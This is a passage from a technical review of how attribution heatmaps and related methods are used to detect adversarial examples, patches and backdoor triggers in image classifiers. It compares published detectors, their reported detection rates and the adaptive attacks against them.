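| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 7 | 66 | 88 |

ML-LOO was trained on examples of the same attack, so these figures are somewhat favourable. Leave-one-out is also slow because it needs one query per input value, or 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

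In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) blacked out the pixels with the highest Integrated Gradients scores and classified the image again, taking a changed label as a sign of attack. On ImageNet photographs, masking the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label of 71% to 97% of adversarial examples, depending on the attack, but also of 33% of ordinary photographs. Masking only 0.1% still changed the label of 18% of ordinary photographs.

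The masking test worked best on adversarial patches. Masking changed the label for 99.7% of images with a banana patch, 98.1% with a toaster patch and 99.2% with a baseball patch. Most of the masked pixels were inside the patch, which is consistent with Brown and colleagues' claim that a patch works by being more salient than any real object. But the test still raises false alarms on ordinary photographs, so it can't be used alone.

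Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a second neural network to recognise attacks from patterns of SHAP values, computed for the neurons of the classifier's last hidden layer instead of the pixels. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 of these neurons and ten classes, so each image gets a "signature" of 640 numbers. They expected an attack to alter fragile features and leave sturdier ones in place. In one example, the signature of an attacked car photograph kept part of the pattern typical of cars and gained part of the pattern typical of cats. The detector reached an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits. On kinds of attack missing from its training data, it reached 0.965 and 0.973.

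It is less clear how much the attribution contributes here. The layer after these neurons computes a weighted sum for each class. For a weighted sum of independent inputs, the Shapley value of neuron $j$ for class $k$ is simply

$$\phi_{jk}=w_{jk}\,(a_j-\bar a_j)$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $\bar a_j$ its average and $w_{jk}$ the weight. If the signatures explain the raw class scores, they are just rescaled activations, and a detector could learn from the activations directly.

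*Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses Grad-CAM and noise to make a modified copy of each input, then compares the predictions for the original and the copy. This method generally detected over 80% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Feature squeezing, an older detector that compares predictions before and after simplifying the image, performed about as well without a heatmap.

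### Adding noise and watching the heatmap

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, add random noise to an input $x$ to get $x'$, and measure how much the class scores $Z$ and the Integrated Gradients heatmap $R$ change:

$$\delta_1=\lVert Z(x')-Z(x)\rVert_1,\qquad \delta_2=\lVert R(x')-R(x)\rVert_1$$

PASA flags the input if either change is abnormal, with thresholds learned from 5,000 ordinary images. Averaged over 14 attack settings, its AUC was 0.93 and 0.80 on two CIFAR-10 networks, 0.81 on CIFAR-100, and 0.87 and 0.79 on two ImageNet networks. These averages were higher than those of four other detectors that don't train on adversarial examples, though PASA did worse than three of them on handwritten digits.

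One of the four was the simple version of ML-LOO, which averaged 0.51 on one of the CIFAR-10 networks, no better than guessing. However, Bhusal and colleagues computed its scores with Integrated Gradients, and Yang and colleagues had found that leave-one-out works better for this purpose.

PASA's results differ greatly between attacks, which its averages don't show. The table shows the percentage of projected gradient descent attacks that PASA detected at a 5% false positive rate.

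| Largest change per pixel | CIFAR-10, ResNet | ImageNet, ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.2 | 99.1 |
| 16/255 | 61.0 | 99.9 |
| 32/255 | 95.2 | 100 |
| 64/255 | 100 | 100 |

A change of 64/255 is a quarter of the full brightness range, which a person would probably notice. Detection also depends on the kind of attack. The basic iterative method is projected gradient descent without the random starting point, and Bhusal and colleagues ran it for 10 steps instead of 40. PASA caught only 16.3% of these attacks on the same ImageNet network with changes of up to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.59 for attacks that limit the overall size of the perturbation. Bhusal and colleagues concede that PASA doesn't work directly on patches.

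PASA also depends on attack data more than its thresholds suggest, because the team chose the noise level by testing which one detected adversarial examples best.

Bhusal and colleagues tested the two measurements separately, which helps show what the heatmap adds. On one CIFAR-10 network, the change in class scores alone was the better signal. On the other, the change in the heatmap alone did almost as well as both together. On ImageNet, the two together clearly beat either alone. The researchers also show mathematically that, for a single-layer network, the change in the heatmap is roughly proportional to the change in the output, which suggests that the two measurements should overlap heavily.

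### The dispute over "Attacks Meet Interpretability"

Tao and colleagues presented "Attacks Meet Interpretability" (AmI), a detector for face-recognition networks, at NeurIPS in 2018. They assumed that a correct identification should depend on features a person would use, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. To find the neurons linked to the nose, for example, they swapped the nose in a photograph for someone else's and noted which neurons changed. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons stayed the same. They called neurons that met both conditions "witnesses".

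AmI runs a second copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses and weakens other neurons. If the two copies identify different people, AmI flags the photograph. Tao and colleagues reported detection rates of 85% to 98% for patches, printed glasses and two gradient attacks.

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concludes that AmI is not robust. Carlini made high-confidence adversarial examples for the original network without using the defence, and tried again whenever AmI rejected one. This eventually succeeded for every photograph, so AmI detected 0% of untargeted attacks. It also wrongly flagged 9.9% of ordinary inputs.

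The 0% figure is right for an attacker who has a copy of the system, because they can make all their attempts in private and submit only the one that works. But AmI rejected most individual attempts. The median number of attempts was 25, so if every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance was just under 3%.

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, traced the disagreement to a setting called $\beta$, which controls how strongly AmI amplifies the witnesses. It multiplies a witness's activation $v$ by

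$$1.15+1-e^{-(v-v_{\min})/(\beta\sigma)}$$

where $v_{\min}$ is the smallest activation and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. For an activation one standard deviation above the minimum, the factor is about 1.17 at the default $\beta=60$ and 1.33 at $\beta=5$.

At the default $\beta$, Ma and colleagues detected 19% and 40% of two kinds of patch attack, whereas Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%. They could match the published rates exactly, but only by choosing $\beta$ separately for different attacks, which a defender can't do without knowing which attack is coming. They used 8 for patches, 12 and 14 for the gradient attacks, and 16.5 and 19 for glasses.

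Ma and colleagues also reproduced Carlini's result at the default setting, $\beta=60$. With $\beta=5$, AmI caught every example it had missed at $\beta=60$, and they concluded that it still works against this attack. That doesn't follow, because an attacker facing $\beta=5$ would look for examples that get past AmI at that setting. Ma and colleagues gave no false positive rate at $\beta=5$.

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) filled part of that gap. It mostly extends the earlier re-evaluation and, despite its title, doesn't propose an improved detector. At $\beta=5$, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that fooled the face-recognition network, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 (about 92%) that the network still recognised correctly. The latter were failed attacks, not ordinary photographs, so 92% isn't the usual false positive rate. AmI caught every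 successful attack at this setting largely because it flagged 93% of all the images it received.

At the default setting, AmI flagged only 10 of 4,251 correctly recognised images, and 10 of the 13 that fooled the network. The two runs aren't fully comparable because the mix of images must have been different. The share that fooled the original network can't depend on $\beta$, yet it rose from 0.3% to 20%. Ma and Ye also found that the results changed with the operating system and the software library, which would be a problem in any security product.

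### When the attacker knows about the detector

Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, but said that designing one wouldn't be trivial because the SHAP calculation isn't differentiable. This offers weak protection, since attackers got past earlier non-differentiable defences by substituting an approximate gradient. Jha and colleagues argued that an attacker would have to fool both the model and the heatmap, and that existing attacks don't manage this. However, the attacks they tested weren't designed to fool both.

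Bhusal and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on a CIFAR-10 network. It fooled the classifier on every image and reduced PASA's AUC from 0.98 to 0.69. Attacks on only one of PASA's two measurements reduced the AUC to about 0.75. The table compares PASA with other methods on the same attacked images.

| Detector | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, attack adapted to PASA |
|---|---|---|
| PASA | 0.98 | 0.69 |
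| ML-LOO, simple version | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| MagNet, which measures how well a denoiser can reconstruct the image | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| A noise test that uses only predictions | 0.14 | 0.35 |

PASA performs best even though the attack targeted it and not the others. Bhusal and colleagues call this result competitive and note that the attack took 28 seconds per image instead of 0.065. The extra time would matter to someone attacking millions of images, but hardly to someone preparing one.

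An AUC of 0.69 is also worse in practice than it may sound. If the scores for ordinary and adversarial images followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.69 would catch about 17% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with about 90% for a detector with an AUC of 0.98.

### Why there is no guarantee

Integrated Gradients does guarantee that an attack changes the heatmap. By completeness, the scores for class $k$ add up to $f_k(x)$ minus the score of a fixed baseline. If an attack turns $x$ into $x^*$, then

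$$\sum_i \left|R_i(x^*)-R_i(x)\right|\;\ge\;\left|f_k(x^*)-f_k(x)\right|$$

An attack that raises the class score by 1.5 must therefore change the heatmap by at least 1.5 in total. This is probably one reason the adaptive attack on PASA couldn't make the heatmaps fully match those of the original images.

But the detector doesn't have access to the original image. It can only compare the new heatmap with those of ordinary images in general, and an ordinary image of class $k$ also has a high score for that class. The adversarial change can also be spread over all the input values, so that each changes very little.

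With other attribution methods, the heatmap may not change at all. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, which are the same for every input. Many small changes to an image along those weights can still flip the prediction, but the saliency map stays identical to the original's, so no threshold can separate the two. Deep networks are nonlinear, and their heatmaps usually do change under attack, but this depends on the network and the attack, and an attacker can look for exceptions.

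Experiments differ on whether adversarial images are more or less sensitive to changes than ordinary ones. In ML-LOO's tests, adversarial images were more sensitive to the removal of pixels. In PASA's tests, adversarial digits were also more sensitive to noise, but adversarial images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were less sensitive. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that ordinary images in the larger datasets lie close to a class boundary, while the attacks push them far into regions where the network's output barely changes.

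The kind of attack probably matters too. Carlini and Wagner's attack can stop just past the decision boundary, whereas an attack that uses all of its allowed perturbation may go much further. Some adversarial images between these extremes should react about as much as ordinary ones do. The AUCs of 0.13 and 0.14 in the table are another sign of this problem. Those two detectors rated attacked images as more normal than ordinary ones, so reversing their scores would have produced fairly good detectors for that attack.

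*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves a guarantee for ensembles that take a vote over many small groups of input features. If an attack changes the result, at least a certain number of the altered features must appear among the highest-scoring ones. This is because the attacker has to change enough votes, and altering a feature affects only the groups that contain it. The proof assumes that the attacker alters at most a fixed number of features, which suits a small patch better than a perturbation that shifts every pixel.

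### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.0001}{0.95\times0.0001+0.05\times0.9999}\approx0.0019$$

With a 5% false positive rate, the detector flags about 500 ordinary inputs out of 10,000 and, on average, 0.95 attacks, so only about one alarm in 530 is real. If a car's camera takes 30 pictures a second, the same rate produces about three false alarms every two seconds.

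Raising the detection rate barely helps, since only about one alarm in 500 would be real even if the detector caught every attack. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one ordinary input in 10,500. Few tests are large enough to confirm such a rate. A tester would need to run about 30,000 ordinary images without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. The ML-LOO and PASA experiments tested about 1,000 ordinary images at a time.

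This problem doesn't show up in test sets that are half adversarial. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses such a set to test a detector for models that combine images and text, with a target false positive rate of 2%. One of its measures is precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. At that false positive rate, a detector that caught 95% of attacks would have a precision of 98% on the balanced set, but below 0.5% if only one input in 10,000 were an attack.

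How much this matters depends on how the system responds to an alarm. A face-recognition gate could easily take a second photograph, but a car that braked at every alarm would be dangerous.

### Detectors that don't use heatmaps

Some current detectors look for inconsistencies inside the network without computing any attribution. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Few Large Shifts* that attacks often cause an unusually large jump in the network's activations at just a few layers. Their detector, RLT, reconstructs the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer and measures the error. It also measures how much the prediction changes when the image is slightly transformed. A large error or change suggests an attack. RLT trains only on ordinary images.

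On CIFAR-10, RLT had an AUC of 0.96 to nearly 1.00 in the reported tests against standard attacks. BEYOND, an earlier detector that relies on a large extra network, scored about 0.99 throughout, including against projected gradient descent with changes of 0.02 per pixel (about 5/255). PASA scored 0.83 against the same type of attack with changes of 8/255, although larger changes should have been easier for it to detect.

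Neither team tested the other's detector, so this comparison is indirect. Both tested the noise method that uses only predictions, and it scored 0.14 against the weakest projected gradient descent attack in the PASA experiments but 0.59 in Yun and colleagues' experiment. Differences in set-up can evidently affect scores as much as differences between detectors. Even so, the published results give no reason to think heatmaps make detection more accurate.

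Adaptive attacks also weaken these detectors. Yun and colleagues measured the share of correctly classified images for which an attacker with full knowledge could not both fool the classifier and evade the detector. With changes of up to 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, that share was only 21% to 23% for RLT. Allowing 25% false positives raised it to 44% to 54%, compared with 19% for BEYOND.

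The corresponding figure for PASA would be around 17% if the bell-curve estimate is right, because the adaptive attack always fooled its classifier. That attack allowed larger changes to the input, so the two figures don't show which detector is better.

RLT did far better with an adversarially trained classifier. Together, they withstood more than 93% of adaptive attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Yun and colleagues don't give a figure for the classifier alone, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. A detection threshold set on one kind of image flagged too many ordinary inputs when conditions changed severely, until the team reset it with new examples.

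More recent work tests adaptive attacks from the start. *Learning to Verify* (2026) trains a detector with such attacks in mind and reports that it catches a substantial portion of them at a 5% false positive rate. But a version without the "signatures" that guide the training had a higher AUC under adaptive attack.

Another approach is to monitor a user's series of queries, because a black-box attacker often has to submit many similar images to find one that works. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), an adaptive attack got past such a detector, but only by adding substantial noise to the image. An attacker who has a copy of the model doesn't need to send those queries.

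## Can a heatmap locate a backdoor trigger so that it can be removed?

A backdoor trigger usually has to work on almost any image, which gives a defender a way to test for one. If a model labels a stop sign "speed limit" and the heatmap scores a yellow square on the sign highest, the defender can paste the square onto other images and check whether the model labels them "speed limit" too. A piece of an ordinary sign would rarely have that effect. The defender can also cover the square and classify the image again. Both methods need an image that contains the trigger, so they can protect a system in use but can't vet a model beforehand.

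### Testing the region on other images

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, designed an early defence of this kind for both backdoor triggers and adversarial patches. It works as follows:

1. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap for the predicted class, and SentiNet keeps every area that scores above 15% of the maximum.
2. This area often includes part of the real object. SentiNet therefore classifies separate segments of the image to find two other likely classes, and makes further masks by subtracting the areas that matter for those classes.
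3. It pastes each masked region onto clean images and counts how many the network now assigns to the suspicious class.
4. It repeats the test with noise in place of the region's content. A large region can cause errors just by hiding the object, but then noise should cause them too.

A simple classifier learns the normal range of these measurements from clean images and flags outliers. On average, SentiNet caught 96.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean images. The pasting takes a lot of computation, since three masks in two versions, each pasted onto 100 clean images, would require 600 extra predictions per input.

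Chou and colleagues also tried seven attacks on SentiNet's components, assuming the attacker knew the whole system. They found that a patch inconspicuous enough in the heatmap to escape detection no longer fooled the network on most images. This argument covers only reusable patches. The pasting test could miss a patch made for a single image, because that patch doesn't have to work on other images.

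*MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) kept the pasting test but changed how the defence finds the region. It computes attributions with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, first for the pixels and then for each hidden layer in turn. If an outlier detector trained on attributions for clean images finds anything unusual, MISA selects the features whose scores are more than two standard deviations above the mean and inserts them into 100 clean images. It reports a trigger if at least half of those images switch to the class predicted for the suspect image.

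Across 409 backdoored networks, MISA caught about 97% of triggers with a fixed pattern and position and 98.7% of triggers that varied. However, it flagged about 15% of clean images and took about 91 times as long as an ordinary prediction. STRIP, an older detector that blends the input with clean images and checks whether the prediction persists, was far faster and flagged at most 3% of clean images. But on German traffic signs, STRIP caught only 26% of fixed triggers, compared with MISA's 99%.

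Attributions helped the outlier detector catch triggered images. When Kiourti and colleagues trained it on the last hidden layer's activations, it caught only 63% to 76% of them. With attributions from that layer, it caught at least 99% but still flagged about 70% of clean images, so MISA relies on the pasting test to clear most of those.

### Covering the region and repainting it

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) cleans every image without first deciding whether it is suspicious, because a self-driving car, for example, can't discard a suspicious road sign. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap and removes the region where the heatmap exceeds a threshold that the defender sets for each task. A generative network, trained to fill holes in unlabelled clean images, then repaints the region before the image goes to the classifier. Without this repair, removing the region lowered accuracy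 by as much as 10%.

Doan and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls all of training but uses a visible trigger that works on any image. On four datasets, their defense, Februus, reduced the attack success rate from 100% to nearly zero without lowering clean accuracy. It also worked against triggers covering up to a quarter of the image and against most of the adaptive attacks tested.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) got much worse results from Februus in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*. The table gives percentages before and after the defence.

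| Network and task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, traffic signs | 99.97 → 77.02 | 99.18 → 0.49 |
| VGG16, faces | 95.52 → 89.59 | 100 → 92.83 |
| MobileNet, faces | 93.30 → 75.56 | 99.39 → 3.48 |

The VGG16 trigger was fairly large. Zhou and colleagues explain that Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted only part of it, and the remainder still activated the backdoor. Some attacks also succeeded when the image contained extra copies of the trigger. On MobileNet, 28.5% succeeded with two copies and 50.9% with three. Clean accuracy fell because Februus removes the most important part of clean images too, and the generative network can't always restore it.

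Zhou and colleagues were comparing Februus with their own defence, and a different threshold might have helped Februus. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger's size has no reliable way to choose a threshold.

### Blocking one region in a vision transformer

*Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Subramanya, Saha and colleagues, 2022) tested a simpler defence on three convolutional networks and three transformers. The defence places a black square on the image at the heatmap's highest point and classifies the image again.

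Their clean-label attack hid the trigger even from someone inspecting the training data. They altered photographs of the target class so that the network represented them much as it represented photographs of another class with the trigger added. They added 600 of these altered images, equal to 0.05% of the ImageNet training set, and trained only the final layer on the combined data. They then pasted the trigger, a square 30 pixels wide, onto test photographs. The table averages results over ten pairs of classes, including one in which the attack made the network classify mountain bikes as iPods.

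| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Overlap of block and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.59 → 58.95 | 55.0 → 49.0 | 0.19 |
| ResNet18 | 66.67 → 55.37 | 41.8 → 42.6 | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | 73.94 → 63.53 | 34.8 → 37.2 | 0.039 |
| ViT-Base | 79.04 → 76.94 | 61.4 → 16.4 | 0.47 |
| PatchConv | 80.26 → 76.00 | 38.4 → 14.4 | 0.27 |
| CaiT | 85.30 → 74.20 | 83.9 → 31.0 | 0.66 |

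Blocking worked much better on the transformers, the last three networks in the table. On ViT-Base it cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 16.4% and raised the share of triggered images classified correctly from 21.4% to 66%. On ResNet50 the attack success rate rose slightly, from 34.8% to 37.2%.

The overlap is the area that the block and the trigger share, divided by the total area they cover. If two equal squares have an overlap of $I$, each covers this fraction of the other:

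$$\frac{2I}{1+I}$$

On average, the block therefore covered at most about 64% of the trigger on ViT-Base and 8% on ResNet50.

Clean accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points on ViT-Base but by 11.1 on CaiT and by 10 to 13 on the convolutional networks. Using the same blocking during training further reduced the attack success rate on the defended ViT-Base, to 12.6%, and raised accuracy on clean images of the attacked classes from 73.2% to 76.4%. The defence doubles prediction time because the network processes each image twice.

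These results assume that the defender knows the approximate size of the trigger, since the block was exactly the same size. Subramanya and colleagues also tried blocks from 10 to 70 pixels wide. The attack success rate was lowest at the correct size, 30 pixels, but almost every size was better than no defence. The defence covers only one place, so an attacker could paste the trigger in two.

Subramanya and colleagues tried three attribution methods on ResNet18, and none helped. They concluded that the architecture, not the attribution method, was responsible. That is plausible but not established, because they made the transformer heatmaps with a different method, which multiplies attention weights by gradients. They also didn't try occlusion, the only method that consistently beat an edge detector when Casper and colleagues planted triggers in convolutional networks.

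The kind of backdoor may matter too. Februus often worked on convolutional networks, but those networks were trained on data containing the trigger and responded to it almost every time. The hidden trigger was weaker, so the real object may have scored about as high on the heatmap.

A defender may not need a heatmap to disrupt a small trigger when the model is a vision transformer. *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2022) deleted random pieces of each image, which sharply reduced the success of local triggers. Clean accuracy on two datasets fell only slightly, even with almost half the image missing. Deletion had much less effect on triggers blended across the whole image.

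### Adversarial patches

The same approach should work on adversarial patches if, as Brown and colleagues argued, a patch fools a network by being more salient than any real object. *IPG* (2025) describes an early defence by Hayes that looked for a dense cluster in the saliency map, removed it and repainted the area. Finding and masking the patch is still a common strategy, according to *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026), but many of the defences it lists don't use attribution. They look for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels or unusually disordered texture, or use a separate network trained to outline patches.

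Some recent defences do use explanations. *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) divides the network's internal features into concepts and masks the pixels linked to the most influential ones. The method does not require the patch's size, and the paper reports higher accuracy than PatchCleanser, a leading defence, on both clean and attacked images. However, the paper leaves adaptive attacks to future work and acknowledges that an attacker might craft a patch to manipulate the concepts.

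*SpaNN* (2025) marks the important neurons in an early layer at many thresholds, rather than just one, and examines how the clusters change. This allows it to detect several patches at once, and its running time doesn't depend on how many there are. Its tests include an adaptive attacker.

Brown and colleagues' assumption fails for some newer patches. *IAP* (2025) optimises patches to be nearly invisible. In about 70% of its attacked images, the brightest part of the Grad-CAM heatmap didn't overlap the patch. The patches, which were made in advance with access to the classifier, also evaded six patch defences with high success rates.

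One of those six was DIFFender, which repairs images with a diffusion model. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that DIFFender's randomness made it less susceptible to adaptive attacks than NutNet, another defence based on a generative model. The two studies tested different tasks, but the IAP result suggests that randomness offers limited protection when the patch is hard to find.

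### Triggers that leave no hot spot

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap may not help if the trigger covers the whole image. MISA's rule for selecting features shows why. Let $\mu$ be the mean attribution score and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, so that the rule selects every pixel with

$$R_i>\mu+2\sigma$$

If a trigger adds the same amount $c$ to every score, the mean rises by $c$ and the standard deviation stays the same, so the rule selects the same pixels as before.

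Large patches can also escape. Suppose that a patch covers a share $p$ of the image, that each of its pixels scores $c$, and that all other pixels score zero. The threshold is then

$$c\left(p+2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)$$

This is below $c$ only if $p$ is less than one fifth. Real heatmaps are less uniform, so part of a larger patch might still stand out, but a rule that selects exceptional pixels works best when the trigger is small.

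Kiourti and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The table shows the percentage of triggered images that MISA detected with pixel attributions and with hidden-layer attributions.

| Trigger | Pixels | Hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 pixels | 93.6 | 99.4 |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 74.3 | 94.0 |
| In the centre of the image | 68.1 | 89.1 |
| Scattered pixels | 67.8 | 97.6 |
| Instagram filter | 0.3 | 94.0 |
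| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.0 | 98.8 |

Triggers in the centre were harder to find because they often overlapped the object, where clean images also have high scores. A trigger made of ordinary content, such as a pair of glasses on a face, can also be hard to find because it is close to features that a face-recognition network would use anyway.

The hidden layers are more useful for detecting filters and smooth patterns, presumably because a change to every pixel can still have its main effect on a few hidden units. But using them raises the false positive rate on networks without a backdoor from 2.8% to 14.7%. MISA can detect a filter this way, but there is no region of the image to cut out or repaint.

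### Searching for the trigger

Zhou and colleagues' own defence, CETF, uses Grad-CAM only to choose where to start looking. It draws a slightly enlarged rectangle around the area that scores above 0.7, then searches inside it for the smallest region that behaves like a trigger. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 40 random rectangles and repeatedly modifies them, keeping those with the highest value of

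$$1000\,a+1000\,b-\frac{s^2}{S}$$

Here $a$ is 1 if covering the rectangle changes the prediction and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the share of ten clean images that switch to the suspicious class when the rectangle is pasted onto them. The last term penalises large rectangles, where $s$ is the rectangle's area and $S$ is the image's area.

CETF reduced the attack success rate to zero on ResNet20 and VGG16 and to 0.72% on MobileNet, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. It also worked when an image contained two or three copies of the trigger. The extracted trigger was accurate enough to repair the models. After further training on two correctly labelled images per class with the trigger pasted on, none of the three networks responded to it.

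The search can take up to about 44,000 predictions per image, although it often stops much earlier. Zhou and colleagues say it could work without Grad-CAM, which mainly saves time. But the search still relies on the trigger being local. In a 160×160-pixel face image, any rectangle covering more than about 28% of the area gets a negative value even if it passes both tests.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, a defence that uses neither heatmaps nor gradients. TRIM divides an image into regions, repaints one region at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. It then repaints every region that changed the prediction. This is close to occlusion with a yes-or-no score, so TRIM still uses the idea behind attribution.

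TRIM reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 97.9% to 3.8%, but also lowered clean accuracy by about six points. When the trigger differed from image to image, 16.3% of attacks still succeeded. All the triggers in the main comparison, including the "blended" one, were 3 pixels square, so the comparison doesn't show that TRIM can remove a pattern blended across the whole image. TRIM also skips any region larger than a quarter of the image, to avoid erasing the main object. Repainting one region takes 5.87 seconds with a diffusion model and 0.02 seconds with a simpler method.

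Like occlusion, TRIM can miss two triggers when either alone would activate the backdoor. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this, but only 3.5% of attacks succeeded in their experiment with two triggers.

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) extracts a description of the image's content, then blurs the whole image and restores it using a diffusion model guided by that description. It uses no attribution and doesn't locate the trigger. Yu and colleagues compared it with BDMAE, which finds and repaints suspicious regions without access to the model's internals. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

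| Trigger | No defence | BDMAE | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Noise blended over the image | 100 | 30.51 | 1.17 |
| Cartoon blended over the image | 99.62 | 97.00 | 2.37 |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.84 | 57.27 | 1.41 |

BDMAE was slightly better on the small patch and far worse on everything else, so a better heatmap alone wouldn't solve spread-out triggers. SemPurify takes about half a second per image, compared with 0.2 seconds for BDMAE, and it alters clean images more. On clean traffic signs, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 90.8% with SemPurify but only to 97.3% with BDMAE. The main experiments on TRIM and SemPurify don't include an attack designed to get past either defence.

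## Can attributions show that a model or its training data was poisoned?

Developers want to find poisoned images before training on them. A buyer checking a trained model for a backdoor before deployment has only clean images, so ordinary heatmaps may reveal nothing. The buyer can get around this by computing attributions for classes the model did not predict.

### Attributions for the wrong class

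Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019) applied this idea to heatmaps in *NeuronInspect*. If "speed limit" is the attacker's target, the heatmap for "speed limit" should look odd even on a clean picture of another sign. They measured how sparse and smooth each class's heatmap was and how much it persisted across images. On handwritten digits and German traffic signs, they reported much better detection than Neural Cleanse, an early method that reconstructs triggers.

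In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) computed attributions for neurons in the layer before the output, rather than for pixels. A counterfactual attribution scores a neuron's contribution to a class other than the predicted one. They expected a backdoor to depend on a few "ghost neurons" that respond to the trigger and, weakly, to ordinary features of the target class.

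A small example shows why a weak response might be enough. If the score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of the neurons' activations $z_i$, gradient times activation gives neuron $i$ the attribution

$$\alpha_{ik}=w_{ik}\,z_i$$

Suppose a trigger neuron has a weight of 5 for "speed limit" and an activation of 0.1 on a clean stop sign. Its attribution is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. An ordinary neuron with a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 0.4 has an attribution of 0.2, so the trigger neuron ranks higher although it is barely active. If its activation on clean images were exactly zero, its attribution would also be zero, and this ranking would not reveal it.

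For each class, Sikka and colleagues rank the neurons by their average attribution over clean images. They then switch neurons on in that order, setting each to twice the highest activation in the layer, and record the model's accuracy. In a backdoored model, accuracy should collapse after a few neurons, because switching them on in effect activates the backdoor, even though the trigger is unknown. In a clean model, it should fall more gradually. A second network, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then classifies the model using the accuracy curves for all classes.

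With Integrated Gradients, the method reached an AUC of 0.95 on digit classifiers. On the first three rounds of models from TrojAI, the US programme on backdoors, it reached 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72. The later rounds had more classes and architectures, and some of their triggers were colour filters over the whole image. The method clearly outperformed Cassandra, a detector that relies on adversarial perturbations, only on the second round, where Cassandra scored 0.59. Cassandra did about as well on the first and third rounds (0.88 and 0.71) and slightly better on digits (0.97), although Sikka and colleagues describe consistent gains over earlier detectors.

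The method's performance depended heavily on the attacker's choice of trigger. In tests on second-round models, the AUC was 0.83 for local triggers and 0.65 for filters. It was 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, 0.63 when it worked on two classes and 0.55, barely better than guessing, when it worked on only one. An attacker who wants a model to mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs needs a trigger that works on only one class.

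### The TrojAI tests

Published detection figures warrant some caution. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Researchers almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it.

TrojAI offers a tougher test. According to the programme's final report by Reese and colleagues, the organisers built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors, and released only some for the research teams to learn from. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which the organisers ran on hidden models on machines without internet access, so nobody could inspect the models by hand or adjust the detector during the run. Teams could still gradually tune their detectors to the hidden test set by submitting about twice a day, so the organisers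 kept a third set to measure how much this had happened.

A Boston University team computed attributions for each model, using either gradient times input (with the loss in place of the class score) or Integrated Gradients, then trained a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by their attributions. This reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on a round of PDF malware detectors. By the same bell-curve estimate as for PASA, the detector of adversarial inputs, an AUC of 0.99 would mean catching about 95% of backdoored models at a 5% false positive rate, while an AUC of 0.75 would mean catching only about 24%.

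The PDF round suited attribution unusually well. The models were small networks of two to seven layers, and their inputs were 135 measurements of a document, such as its page count. Each measurement has the same position and meaning in every model, so a classifier can learn what its attribution normally looks like. This is harder with photographs, where a trigger such as a yellow square can be anywhere in the image. The organisers had also used SHAP to choose the PDF trigger, building it from the 3 to 30 features that mattered most to a clean model, so the backdoor was in the features that an attribution method would rank highest anyway.

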